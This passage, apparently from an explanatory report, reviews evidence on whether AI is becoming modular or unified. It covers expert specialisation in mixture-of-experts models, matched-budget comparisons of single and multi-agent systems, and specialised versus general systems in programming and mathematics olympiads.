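To test whether the committee matters, Wang, Xu and colleagues switched it off in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The model's score fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer and to 3% in a late one, and it gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. With the late layer's committee off, about 5% of the answers it did give were right, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. The model therefore probably lost some of its ability to produce a usable answer, as well as knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that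 they did not systematically compare this with switching off random experts, which might also have lowered the score.

Another reason for caution about the 0.87 is that, by default, they recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. MMLU questions share a format, so their last tokens may resemble one another more than the subjects do. The committee's membership was also sensitive to how many experts the model could use per token. When they cut this number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained.

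### Different measures, different verdicts

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B as a check on their method, and it looked much more modular. The Jaccard similarity was 0.60 between the expert sets for different languages, but only 0.19 between the sets for languages and those for tasks.

Part of the gap comes from which kinds of text are compared. School subjects in English multiple-choice form have more in common than, say, Arabic prose and computer code. How the experts are ranked also matters. Suppose expert A takes 30% of the routing weight on mathematics and 29% on law, while expert B takes 5% and 0.5%. Ranked by total weight, A leads in both subjects, so the subjects look alike. Salomone and colleagues ranked experts by lift, which compares an expert's weight on one kind of text with its usual weight. By that measure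 B stands out as a mathematics expert, though both rankings describe the network correctly.

A whole expert may also be the wrong unit for studying specialisation. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored the individual neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each one contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They then selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. These figures are plain shares, and Jaccard scores would be lower.

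The specialised neurons clustered in some experts more than in others, but those experts also held neurons for other subjects. A router can therefore send mathematics and medicine to many of the same experts even though different neurons within them do much of the processing. Zhou and colleagues also found that the format of a task changed which neurons mattered, with multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same content sharing only 35% of their top neurons. This adds to the suspicion that a benchmark made up entirely of multiple-choice questions exaggerates how much different subjects share.

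Researchers disagree about how narrowly individual experts specialise. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), describes experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) or completing the names of chemicals. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) identifies experts for subfields, such as one for Java and another for web pages within the domain of code. Lasy and colleagues found instead that experts handle bundles of unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 text features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. A true domain specialist would have all 20 in one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the average expert had them in 11 groups, compared with about 17 if the features were assigned at random.

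The way researchers choose examples explains some of this disagreement. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most strongly, so the labels describe its peak activity. Lasy and colleagues looked at the range of inputs that activate an expert. An expert could close brackets in the passages where it is most active and still do many other things elsewhere. As numerical evidence, Herbst and colleagues also report that experts in late layers look more specialised when the vocabulary is sorted into 5,000 clusters than when it is sorted into 10. But merging fine categories into coarse ones tends to lower this kind of score, so some of that difference comes from the merging itself.

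Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes for the bundles. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute. If training penalises uneven use of the experts within a small batch of text, and that batch is mostly about medicine, the penalty spreads medical tokens over all the experts.

All these patterns are limited evidence of specialisation, because they don't show what each expert contributes. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that routers apply a simple linear calculation to the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. If legal and medical texts go to different experts, earlier layers already represent them differently, but the experts themselves might still be interchangeable.

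### Removing experts on purpose

The stronger test is to remove a group of experts and see which subjects the model gets worse at. Salomone and colleagues did this with Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any token. Before removing anything, they assigned 16 experts to each of six families: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They counted a family as a module if removing it harmed performance on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the worst harm to a related subject was at most a third of the harm to its own.

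Only the Arabic family passed the stricter statistical rule. Removing that family raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Arabic text about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. The worst side effect was on English, where perplexity rose by about half.

A looser rule that ignores statistical uncertainty also admitted Spanish and mathematics, but neither result was stable. Spanish passed comfortably on one collection of texts. On another it passed by a hair, because removing its experts also damaged Arabic. Mathematics looked separate when they measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. When they had it solve problems, removing the mathematics experts lowered its mathematics score by 16 points and its score on a general test by 11. (Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the sizes are rough.)

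Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages can separate because they differ on the surface, while mathematics and code share machinery. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models that also process images. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, they report that many experts receive mainly image patches or mainly text. The hidden states used for routing clustered by domain for images, with medical scans apart from satellite pictures, and more by part of speech for text. A network may therefore separate inputs that look different without separating the reasoning it applies to them.

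The removal test also seems to contradict the finding of a standing committee. In Command A+, switching off as many as 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the score on a general test by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. But Command A+ spreads its work far more evenly. The busier half of its experts carry about 62% of the routing weight, whereas three or four committee members can carry that much in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The two research groups also measured routing differently. Perhaps only some networks have an indispensable core, but with one model on each side this is only a guess.

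### EMO, a network trained to come apart

The experiments so far looked for modules in networks that were not trained to be modular. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead changed the training to encourage modularity. Its method relies on tokens in the same document usually belonging to one subject. For each document, it averages the router's weights over all the tokens and keeps the top d experts as a pool. Every token in the document must then choose its eight experts from that pool. Different documents can have different pools, and nobody has to label the subjects.

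To make this work, Wang, Bhagia and Min balanced the load across experts over large batches of documents. Balancing over only a few documents at a time would conflict with the pools, because it spreads each document's tokens over all the experts. They also drew the pool size at random for each document, from eight experts up to all 127 routed ones, because a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 performed worse with subsets of other sizes.

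Their main model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. They compared it with a standard mixture-of-experts model that had the same architecture and training data. For each subject, they used a few example questions to find the most relevant experts and discarded the rest.

With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average across subjects, and with 12.5% it lost about 3. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely above guessing. A more sophisticated method of choosing experts did not prevent the standard model's large losses. Tokens with similar routing formed groups such as prepositions or proper names in the standard model, and health or US politics in EMO.

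Wang, Bhagia and Min write that the complete EMO model matches the standard one. Their scores are close, but EMO is behind on four of the five measures:

| Test, with all experts available | Standard model | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Average of five benchmarks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
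| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

A shorter training run, on 130 billion tokens, gave the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four benchmarks. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but the repeated pattern suggests that EMO's design slightly reduces performance. That would make sense, because the pools prevent EMO from using some combinations of experts that the standard model can use. EMO is slightly worse for a company that needs the whole model, but much better for one that needs a single subject and has little memory to spare.

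The saving also disappears when the work is mixed. Wang, Bhagia and Min left MMLU's catch-all category, "other", out of their averages because it isn't a single subject. In the shorter run, EMO subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models on the specific subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as further evidence that abilities are located in particular groups of experts. It also means that a buyer has to know in advance what the model will be used for.

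EMO is tiny by commercial standards, and its scores are low. It scores only 12% on school mathematics, which makes it hard to measure what a subset has lost. The disadvantage of the pools could shrink in a larger network, which has more experts to spare, or grow if harder tasks combine more subjects. Command A+ is much larger, but Salomone and colleagues tested modules that might have arisen by accident, so their result is weak evidence of how EMO's method would behave at that size.

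### Training the parts separately

Subsets of EMO's experts can work without the rest of the network, which is not normally true of mixture-of-experts networks. Training a subset separately is harder. In a preliminary trial, Wang, Bhagia and Min took out 32 experts, trained them further, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but less than the subset had on its own. Some of what the subset learned evidently depended on the other experts being absent.

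Marsili and colleagues got a more practical result with existing models. They identified the experts relevant to mathematics, medicine or satellite images, and trained those while freezing the others. This matched or beat retraining the full model, while updating only 22–47% of the parameters and taking about a quarter of the time. Developers can therefore improve one part of a network at a time, at least when making adjustments after the main training run.

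FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX go furthest towards real separation. In both, developers divide the training data into preset domains such as mathematics and medicine, train a separate expert on each, and merge the experts into one mixture-of-experts network. Each expert is designed to be able to work alone. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that someone has to label the data, that many documents fit no single label, and that a fixed set of domains makes the combined model less flexible and less capable. They are promoting a rival method, but their objection resembles Sutton's bitter lesson.

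The difference between EMO and preset domains matters for forecasting. EMO's subsets tend to improve together because they come out of one training run and depend on the same non-expert layers, including the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. But experts trained on preset domains can improve at different speeds and in different organisations.

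## Experiments comparing one agent with several at equal cost

Developers can also divide work among whole models. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, and uses the result to choose the next one. A multi-agent system puts several agents on one task and lets them exchange messages. These systems often beat a single agent in published comparisons, but they usually use more computation.

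### What equal cost means

Suppose a question is 500 tokens long and an agent writes a 500-token reply, so a single reply uses 1,000 tokens. If five agents hold a two-round debate, each answers alone in the first round, using 5,000 tokens in total. In the second round, each agent rereads the question, reads the other four answers (2,000 tokens) and writes a new one, which uses 3,000 tokens per agent, or 15,000 for the group. The whole debate uses 20,000 tokens, twenty times as many as a single reply.

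A fair comparison gives each arrangement 20,000 tokens:

| Arrangement | Calls to the model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that thinks for longer | 1 | 500 | 19,500 |
| Five agents that vote | 5 | 2,500 | 17,500 |
| Five agents that debate | 10 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The debaters spend three-quarters of their budget on reading. (AI companies usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written, so the debate would look better if the budget were in dollars.)

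Voting is a strong rival because it needs no communication. If each answer has a 67% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right about 80% of the time. Real gains are smaller, partly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives averages from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, which covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run scored 67.0%, a vote among five scored 74.7%, and a two-round debate among five scored 71.5%. The votes were the debaters' own first-round answers, so on average, taking the majority of those answers was more accurate than continuing the debate.

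For such cases, *PACE* lists six resources that an experiment could match: thinking tokens (those a model writes while reasoning, before its answer), total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so the researcher declares in advance which ones to match. Under its rule, a team's gain counts only if the baseline used at least as much of those resources. A baseline that used no more of them and scored at least as well is enough to rule out a gain.

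Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies in this way. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single run, the team lost its advantage in 53 once the single agent could make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents given several attempts or a matched budget. One study in a separate category favoured teams. The nine studies are a small sample of a large literature.

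The rule also helps with experiments that measure cost without matching it. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six well-known multi-agent designs and a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. Each design attempted 3,302 tasks three times.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Gain over one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | Unclear: scored higher but used more |
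| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | No |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | No |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | Unclear: scored lower but used less |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | Unclear: scored lower but used less |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | Unclear: scored lower but used less |

EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' instructions as it goes, outscored the single agent in all three runs. About two-thirds of its lead came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 95% and the single agent scored 78%.

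A team of agents most clearly beat a single agent on GAIA, a separate test that requires web searches, file inspection and tool use. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and hands the pieces to other agents, solved 46.7% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This result meets the rule, but it comes from a single run on 165 tasks, and the difference was only 15 tasks.

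### An argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass along. The messages come from C, so a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

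I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is that anyone who has C could write the messages M and then use them as the receiving agent would, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

The condition is that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. A tired reader may do better with a summary than with a 300-page file, even though a fully attentive reader would do at least as well with the file. If C̃ is the part of the context that an agent uses, the theorem doesn't determine whether C̃ or M is more informative. The theorem also doesn't account for effort. A summary adds no information to the file, but it can save the next reader a lot of work, which matters because models have limited computation.

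Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets and required chaining several facts together. A single agent and each of five team designs got the same number of thinking tokens. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps for successive agents. In the subtask design, agents work on separate parts in parallel. The roles design gives each agent a job, such as sceptic or fact extractor. The fourth design is a debate, and the fifth is an ensemble, where a judge picks the best of several independent answers.

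| Average accuracy | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first column because hardly any reasoning fits into 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads every team by at least 3 points. By 10,000 tokens, three of the teams have almost caught up, so their main disadvantage is that they need more tokens. The single agent also used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed.

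Tran and Kiela's main claim is that one agent was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. They count systems as level when their margins of error overlap, which is a generous standard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 3 to 5 points above the ordinary single agent at all five of those budgets. This may be partly because Gemini tends to stop thinking long before it reaches its limit, so a team that calls it several times gets more thinking out of the same nominal budget. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, the gap shrank by more than half.

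They then damaged the context on purpose, using one model (Qwen3) and one dataset (MuSiQue). When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. At 30%, the single agent was still ahead. It also kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is the test closest to ordinary clutter. Text in which most words are random is rare in practice, so the experiment doesn't show that users often meet conditions in which the team does better.

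### Tasks that need tools and planning

Tran and Kiela's tasks required only reasoning. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues studied tasks in which agents act and respond to the results. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their 2025 preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gives detailed results.

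The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out work and checks what comes back. The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk to one another. The table shows the relative change in score when each of the first two kinds of team replaced the single agent.

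| Task | One agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Averaged over every team and benchmark, the change was −0.3%.

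Records of the agents' steps show why finance and Minecraft came out so differently. When several agents assess a company, one can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can look at its operations, all without waiting for each other. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

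Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and concluded that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases on the software-bug and command-line benchmarks.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than that makes it sound. The model represents the threshold as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This term is not significant when Kim and colleagues correct for testing many terms at once, and they report it as unconfirmed once they allow for having only six benchmarks. The term that survives both corrections is the single agent's score by itself, which mostly shows that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well. Of the 16 predictions, 15 succeeded, but they rest on tests of only 20 tasks each, with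 a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Noise alone would produce some of the pattern, because a single agent that scores low by chance makes any team look helpful, and one that scores high by chance does the opposite. Debating teams also gained on office tasks, where one agent scored well above 45%. The published paper calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems right.

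The model's other terms are a warning about curve fitting. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) described a version of the study with 180 combinations across four benchmarks. In that version, communication overhead did much more harm on tasks with many tools, with a coefficient of −0.162. With all six benchmarks, the coefficient shrinks to −0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The full model has 20 parameters and explains 37% of the variation in data held back from fitting. A version with four parameters, based on the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%.

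It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and describe the reasoning tokens as matched too. But they report that centralised teams took 28 turns per task while single agents took seven, and that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. If the teams used more computation, their losses on planning and software are more convincing, but some of their 81% gain in finance may have come from the extra computation.

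### Spending more on purpose

AI developers report much larger gains. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a research question and sends several subagents to search in parallel. The lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

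The comparison was not at equal cost. Anthropic estimates that its single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of hard web searches, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* likewise attributes many of the gains from these systems to extra tokens.

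A matched-budget experiment can't settle whether a multi-agent system is worth building, however, because a buyer also wants to know whether one agent could make use of a larger budget. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, ten times as many thinking tokens raised the single agent's accuracy only from 41.8% to 42.6%. A single agent can also hold only a limited amount of text at once, which was 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's system. Subagents have their own separate limits and return only the relevant information. Anthropic also reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%. A comparison that holds tokens constant doesn't show these benefits of organisation.

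One detail in Anthropic's account favours the unified side. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. Better training therefore helped more than this much extra computation, however the agents were organised.

### When several agents help

Teams do best on work that splits into independent parts, such as the finance tasks, the search for board members and many GAIA tasks. Programming usually doesn't split this way. Anthropic says that most coding has fewer parallel parts than research, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment, CooperBench, in which two agents sharing a coding job did worse than one. Even on suitable work, adding agents eventually stops helping, because communication overhead grows faster than the team. In the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, going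 from five agents to ten roughly triples the number of turns.

A team can also help when the material is too long or too corrupted for one agent to use well. Tran and Kiela's theory allows for this exception, but they tested it only narrowly, and context limits have tended to rise as models improve.

Agents can also check one another, though checking can do harm. In a simple model in *PACE*, each round of discussion corrects a share a of the agents who are wrong and misleads a share b of those who are right. Discussion then raises accuracy only while accuracy is below a/(a + b). If it corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the limit is 75%, because above that level discussion misleads more agents than it corrects. This would explain why teams help less as single agents improve, but the limit would vary by task rather than stay at 45%. Fu and colleagues found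 that discussion in ChatEval did clear harm on 371 school mathematics problems, turning 36 correct answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into correct ones.

In most of these experiments every agent could see the same question, so the messages could not contain any new evidence. Communication can help more when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a test of this kind, splitting the evidence among debating agents. They scored higher than a vote with a smaller budget, but lower than a placebo debate with mismatched content and lower than random guessing among the four options. The agents had useful evidence to share but failed to use it. This may reflect the limits of current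 models, which the researchers organised with instructions and did not train as a team, more than the limits of teams in general.

### Teams of different models

Nearly all these teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. Since every member has the same abilities and gaps, the experiments test whether dividing the labour helps, but provide little evidence about dividing skills among members.

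Kim and colleagues ran a small trial of mixed teams, testing 13 combinations of models on the web research benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. Among Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored 32%. The same arrangement lowered scores for OpenAI's and Google's models. In all three families, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which suggests that doing the research was harder than assigning it.

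Anthropic's team of research agents also mixed models, with a strong lead and cheaper subagents, but Anthropic did not report how an all-Opus team would have done. These mixed teams combine stronger and weaker general models rather than models trained for different fields, such as law and chemistry. Patchwork AGI would need teams of specialists, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work.

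## What developers have built since 2019

The experiments so far compared arrangements that researchers chose, mostly at small scale. Developers have meanwhile built much larger systems, and their design choices are also evidence. This evidence is observational because nobody changed only the division of labour while keeping the budget, data and date fixed.

Commercial motives also affect which systems get built and what outsiders know about them. A company may sell one general assistant because one subscription is easy to market, even if a set of specialists would be cheaper to run. Many designs are also secret. After OpenAI released GPT-4, outsiders argued about whether it was one model or eight. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts this debate and points out that both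 sides could be right if the eight were experts inside one mixture-of-experts network. Because developers publicise their successes, a list of famous systems leaves out most of the failed ones, both specialist and generalist.

### How models absorb the systems around them

Schiestle and Imbrie call a system compound if it combines at least one AI model with other parts that handle data in ways the model did not learn in training. A common example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the user's question before the model answers. Their main claim is that progress runs in a cycle. Developers first get a new result by building other parts around a model, and later train a model that gets the same result without them. The better model then makes new compound systems possible.

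Their first case is the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, announced in 2016, had two neural networks. One proposed moves and the other estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. A year later, AlphaGo Zero had a single network that did both jobs. It beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It became stronger than AlphaGo within 72 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo had trained for months.

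The merger doesn't account for all of this improvement, because DeepMind also stopped using human games and trained AlphaGo Zero entirely through self-play. AlphaGo Zero also kept the search procedure, so part of the compound system remained outside the network.

The second case is closer to today's models. Users of early language models got better answers when their prompts told the model to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason this way by default.

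Schiestle and Imbrie give two less famous examples. Researchers with Ant Group built OneGen, a single model that both finds documents and writes the answer, but it was not yet widely used at the time of the CSET report. AI safety researchers learned to steer a model by adding separately computed adjustments to its internal state while it ran. They later used the same idea in training to make a model interrupt itself when it starts to produce harmful output.

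These cases show that absorption happens, but not how often, since Schiestle and Imbrie don't count the tricks that stayed outside the model. There are good reasons for some to stay outside. For example, a model's parameters can't store news published after its training, so it will still need a search engine. Training can even strengthen a modular arrangement. Cohere trained its Command R models specifically to work inside retrieval systems, alongside separate models that find and rank the documents.

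If the cycle is typical, the best systems in any given year will consist of a model plus extra parts, because developers have not yet trained the latest tricks into the model. This would be true even if AI were steadily becoming more unified, so a single year's systems are weak evidence for modularity. Following one function over several years, to see whether developers train it into the model, is more informative.

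### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI specialised o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialised model, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming problems and used a selection strategy that engineers designed by hand.

The strategy worked on one subtask at a time. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs, along with 256 test inputs. Software ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

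In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. With 50 randomly chosen submissions it would have averaged 156, so the hand-made strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, later scored 395.64 on the same six problems without that strategy, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the contributions more finely.

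| System | Codeforces rating | Share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without reasoning training | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Extra training on code added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection strategy added another 407. The step from that specialised system to o3 added 510. In this case, specialising the model raised the rating about as much as moving to the next model did.

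OpenAI's researchers concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had removed the need for hand-built strategies. o3's behaviour is good evidence for this. When answers were hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs. This resembles part of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi, and fits the cycle that Schiestle and Imbrie describe.

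But o3 also had more training than o1, and the paper gives no score for o3 with the old strategy added. The comparison therefore shows that a new general model beat an old specialised one, but not whether specialising o3 would have helped. o3 also had some outside help, since OpenAI generated 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest took place.

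Developers with weaker models soon revived hand-built strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the model, using a collection of contest problems, two stages of contest training and a procedure for repeatedly correcting its answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) does something similar for mathematics with Nemotron, an NVIDIA model.

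Specialisation here seems to be a way to catch up. A team that can't afford the largest training run can still get a frontier result on one kind of task, often about a year after general models do.

### The mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad with two different kinds of system in consecutive years. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the first, which combined two specialized systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

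AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

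People also had to translate the problems into formal language first. Critics of modular systems worried about human-designed interfaces like this because they can leave things out. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original AlphaGeometry's language covered 66% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Extending the language raised coverage to 88%, which still left about one problem in eight that the system could not attempt, however good its solver became.

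In 2025, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, to solve problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model ran in a mode called Deep Think, which explores several solutions at once and can combine them. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

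This was a win for the unified approach, but Google DeepMind had added to the public product by giving the winning system extra training on proofs and multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. In the same article, Google DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh says that a Deep Think system without the olympiad material gets the same score as the winning system. If he is right, the gain came from general reasoning ability and more computation rather than from the olympiad material. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the olympiad's graders confirmed the answers but did not examine the system.

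OpenAI announced the same score at nearly the same time, with what it called a general-purpose reasoning model that used no outside tools. OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture. The problems also differed between the two years, so the scores of 28 and 35 are not directly comparable. Removing the human translators is stronger evidence than the seven extra points, because it doesn't depend on how hard each exam was.

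Luong and Lockhart write that Google DeepMind is continuing work on its specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. They expect the most useful systems to combine fluent language with formally checked proofs. A separate checker is valuable because its judgement is independent of the model that wrote the proof.

### Specialists and teams that remain

Outside contests, some specialised models have lasted. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from structures measured in laboratories, and it outputs coordinates, not text. Training on general text gives a model little practice at this task. AlphaFold therefore closely fits Drexler's picture of a bounded service, and a general model can call it as a tool.

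Developers also sell versions of general models for particular fields. In September 2026, for example, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash together with a cybersecurity version, as iClarified reported in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Such versions share an origin with the general product, so they will usually improve when it does.

Some new companies want to divide AI systems more thoroughly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, quotes one called Noeri, which wants "many small, specialized intelligences" in place of a single model. Noeri says its research shows that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform frontier models for much less money. The start-up is reporting on its own work, and the matched-budget experiments give reasons to ask what its comparison held constant.

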